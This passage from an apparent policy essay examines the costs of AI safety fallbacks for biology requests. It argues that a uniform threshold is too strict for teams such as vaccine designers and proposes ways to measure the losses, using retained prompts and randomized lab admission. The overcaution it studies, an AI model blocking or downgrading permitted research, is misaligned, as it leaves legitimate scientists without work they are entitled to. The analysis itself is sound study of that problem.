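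Averages are also misleading because the losses are so uneven. A provider that uses one value of *B* for all of biology will be too strict with a team designing a vaccine, and possibly too lenient with people whose questions are worth little to them. It would do better to estimate *B* separately for each type of request.

Providers could measure some of this fairly easily. Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. It could have used those records to estimate how many people accepted Opus's answer after a fallback, how many reworded the question and how many gave up.

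Measuring the effect on research would take longer. Anthropic is admitting laboratories to its verification programme in stages. If more qualified laboratories apply than it can admit at once, it could admit them in random order and compare the progress of admitted and waiting laboratories over the same six months. This would apply the method of the uplift trials to scientists and estimate how much working without a model slows them down. Six months would be too short to show any effect on patients, but the comparison could show whether the waiting laboratories finished fewer experiments or merely used another company's model.
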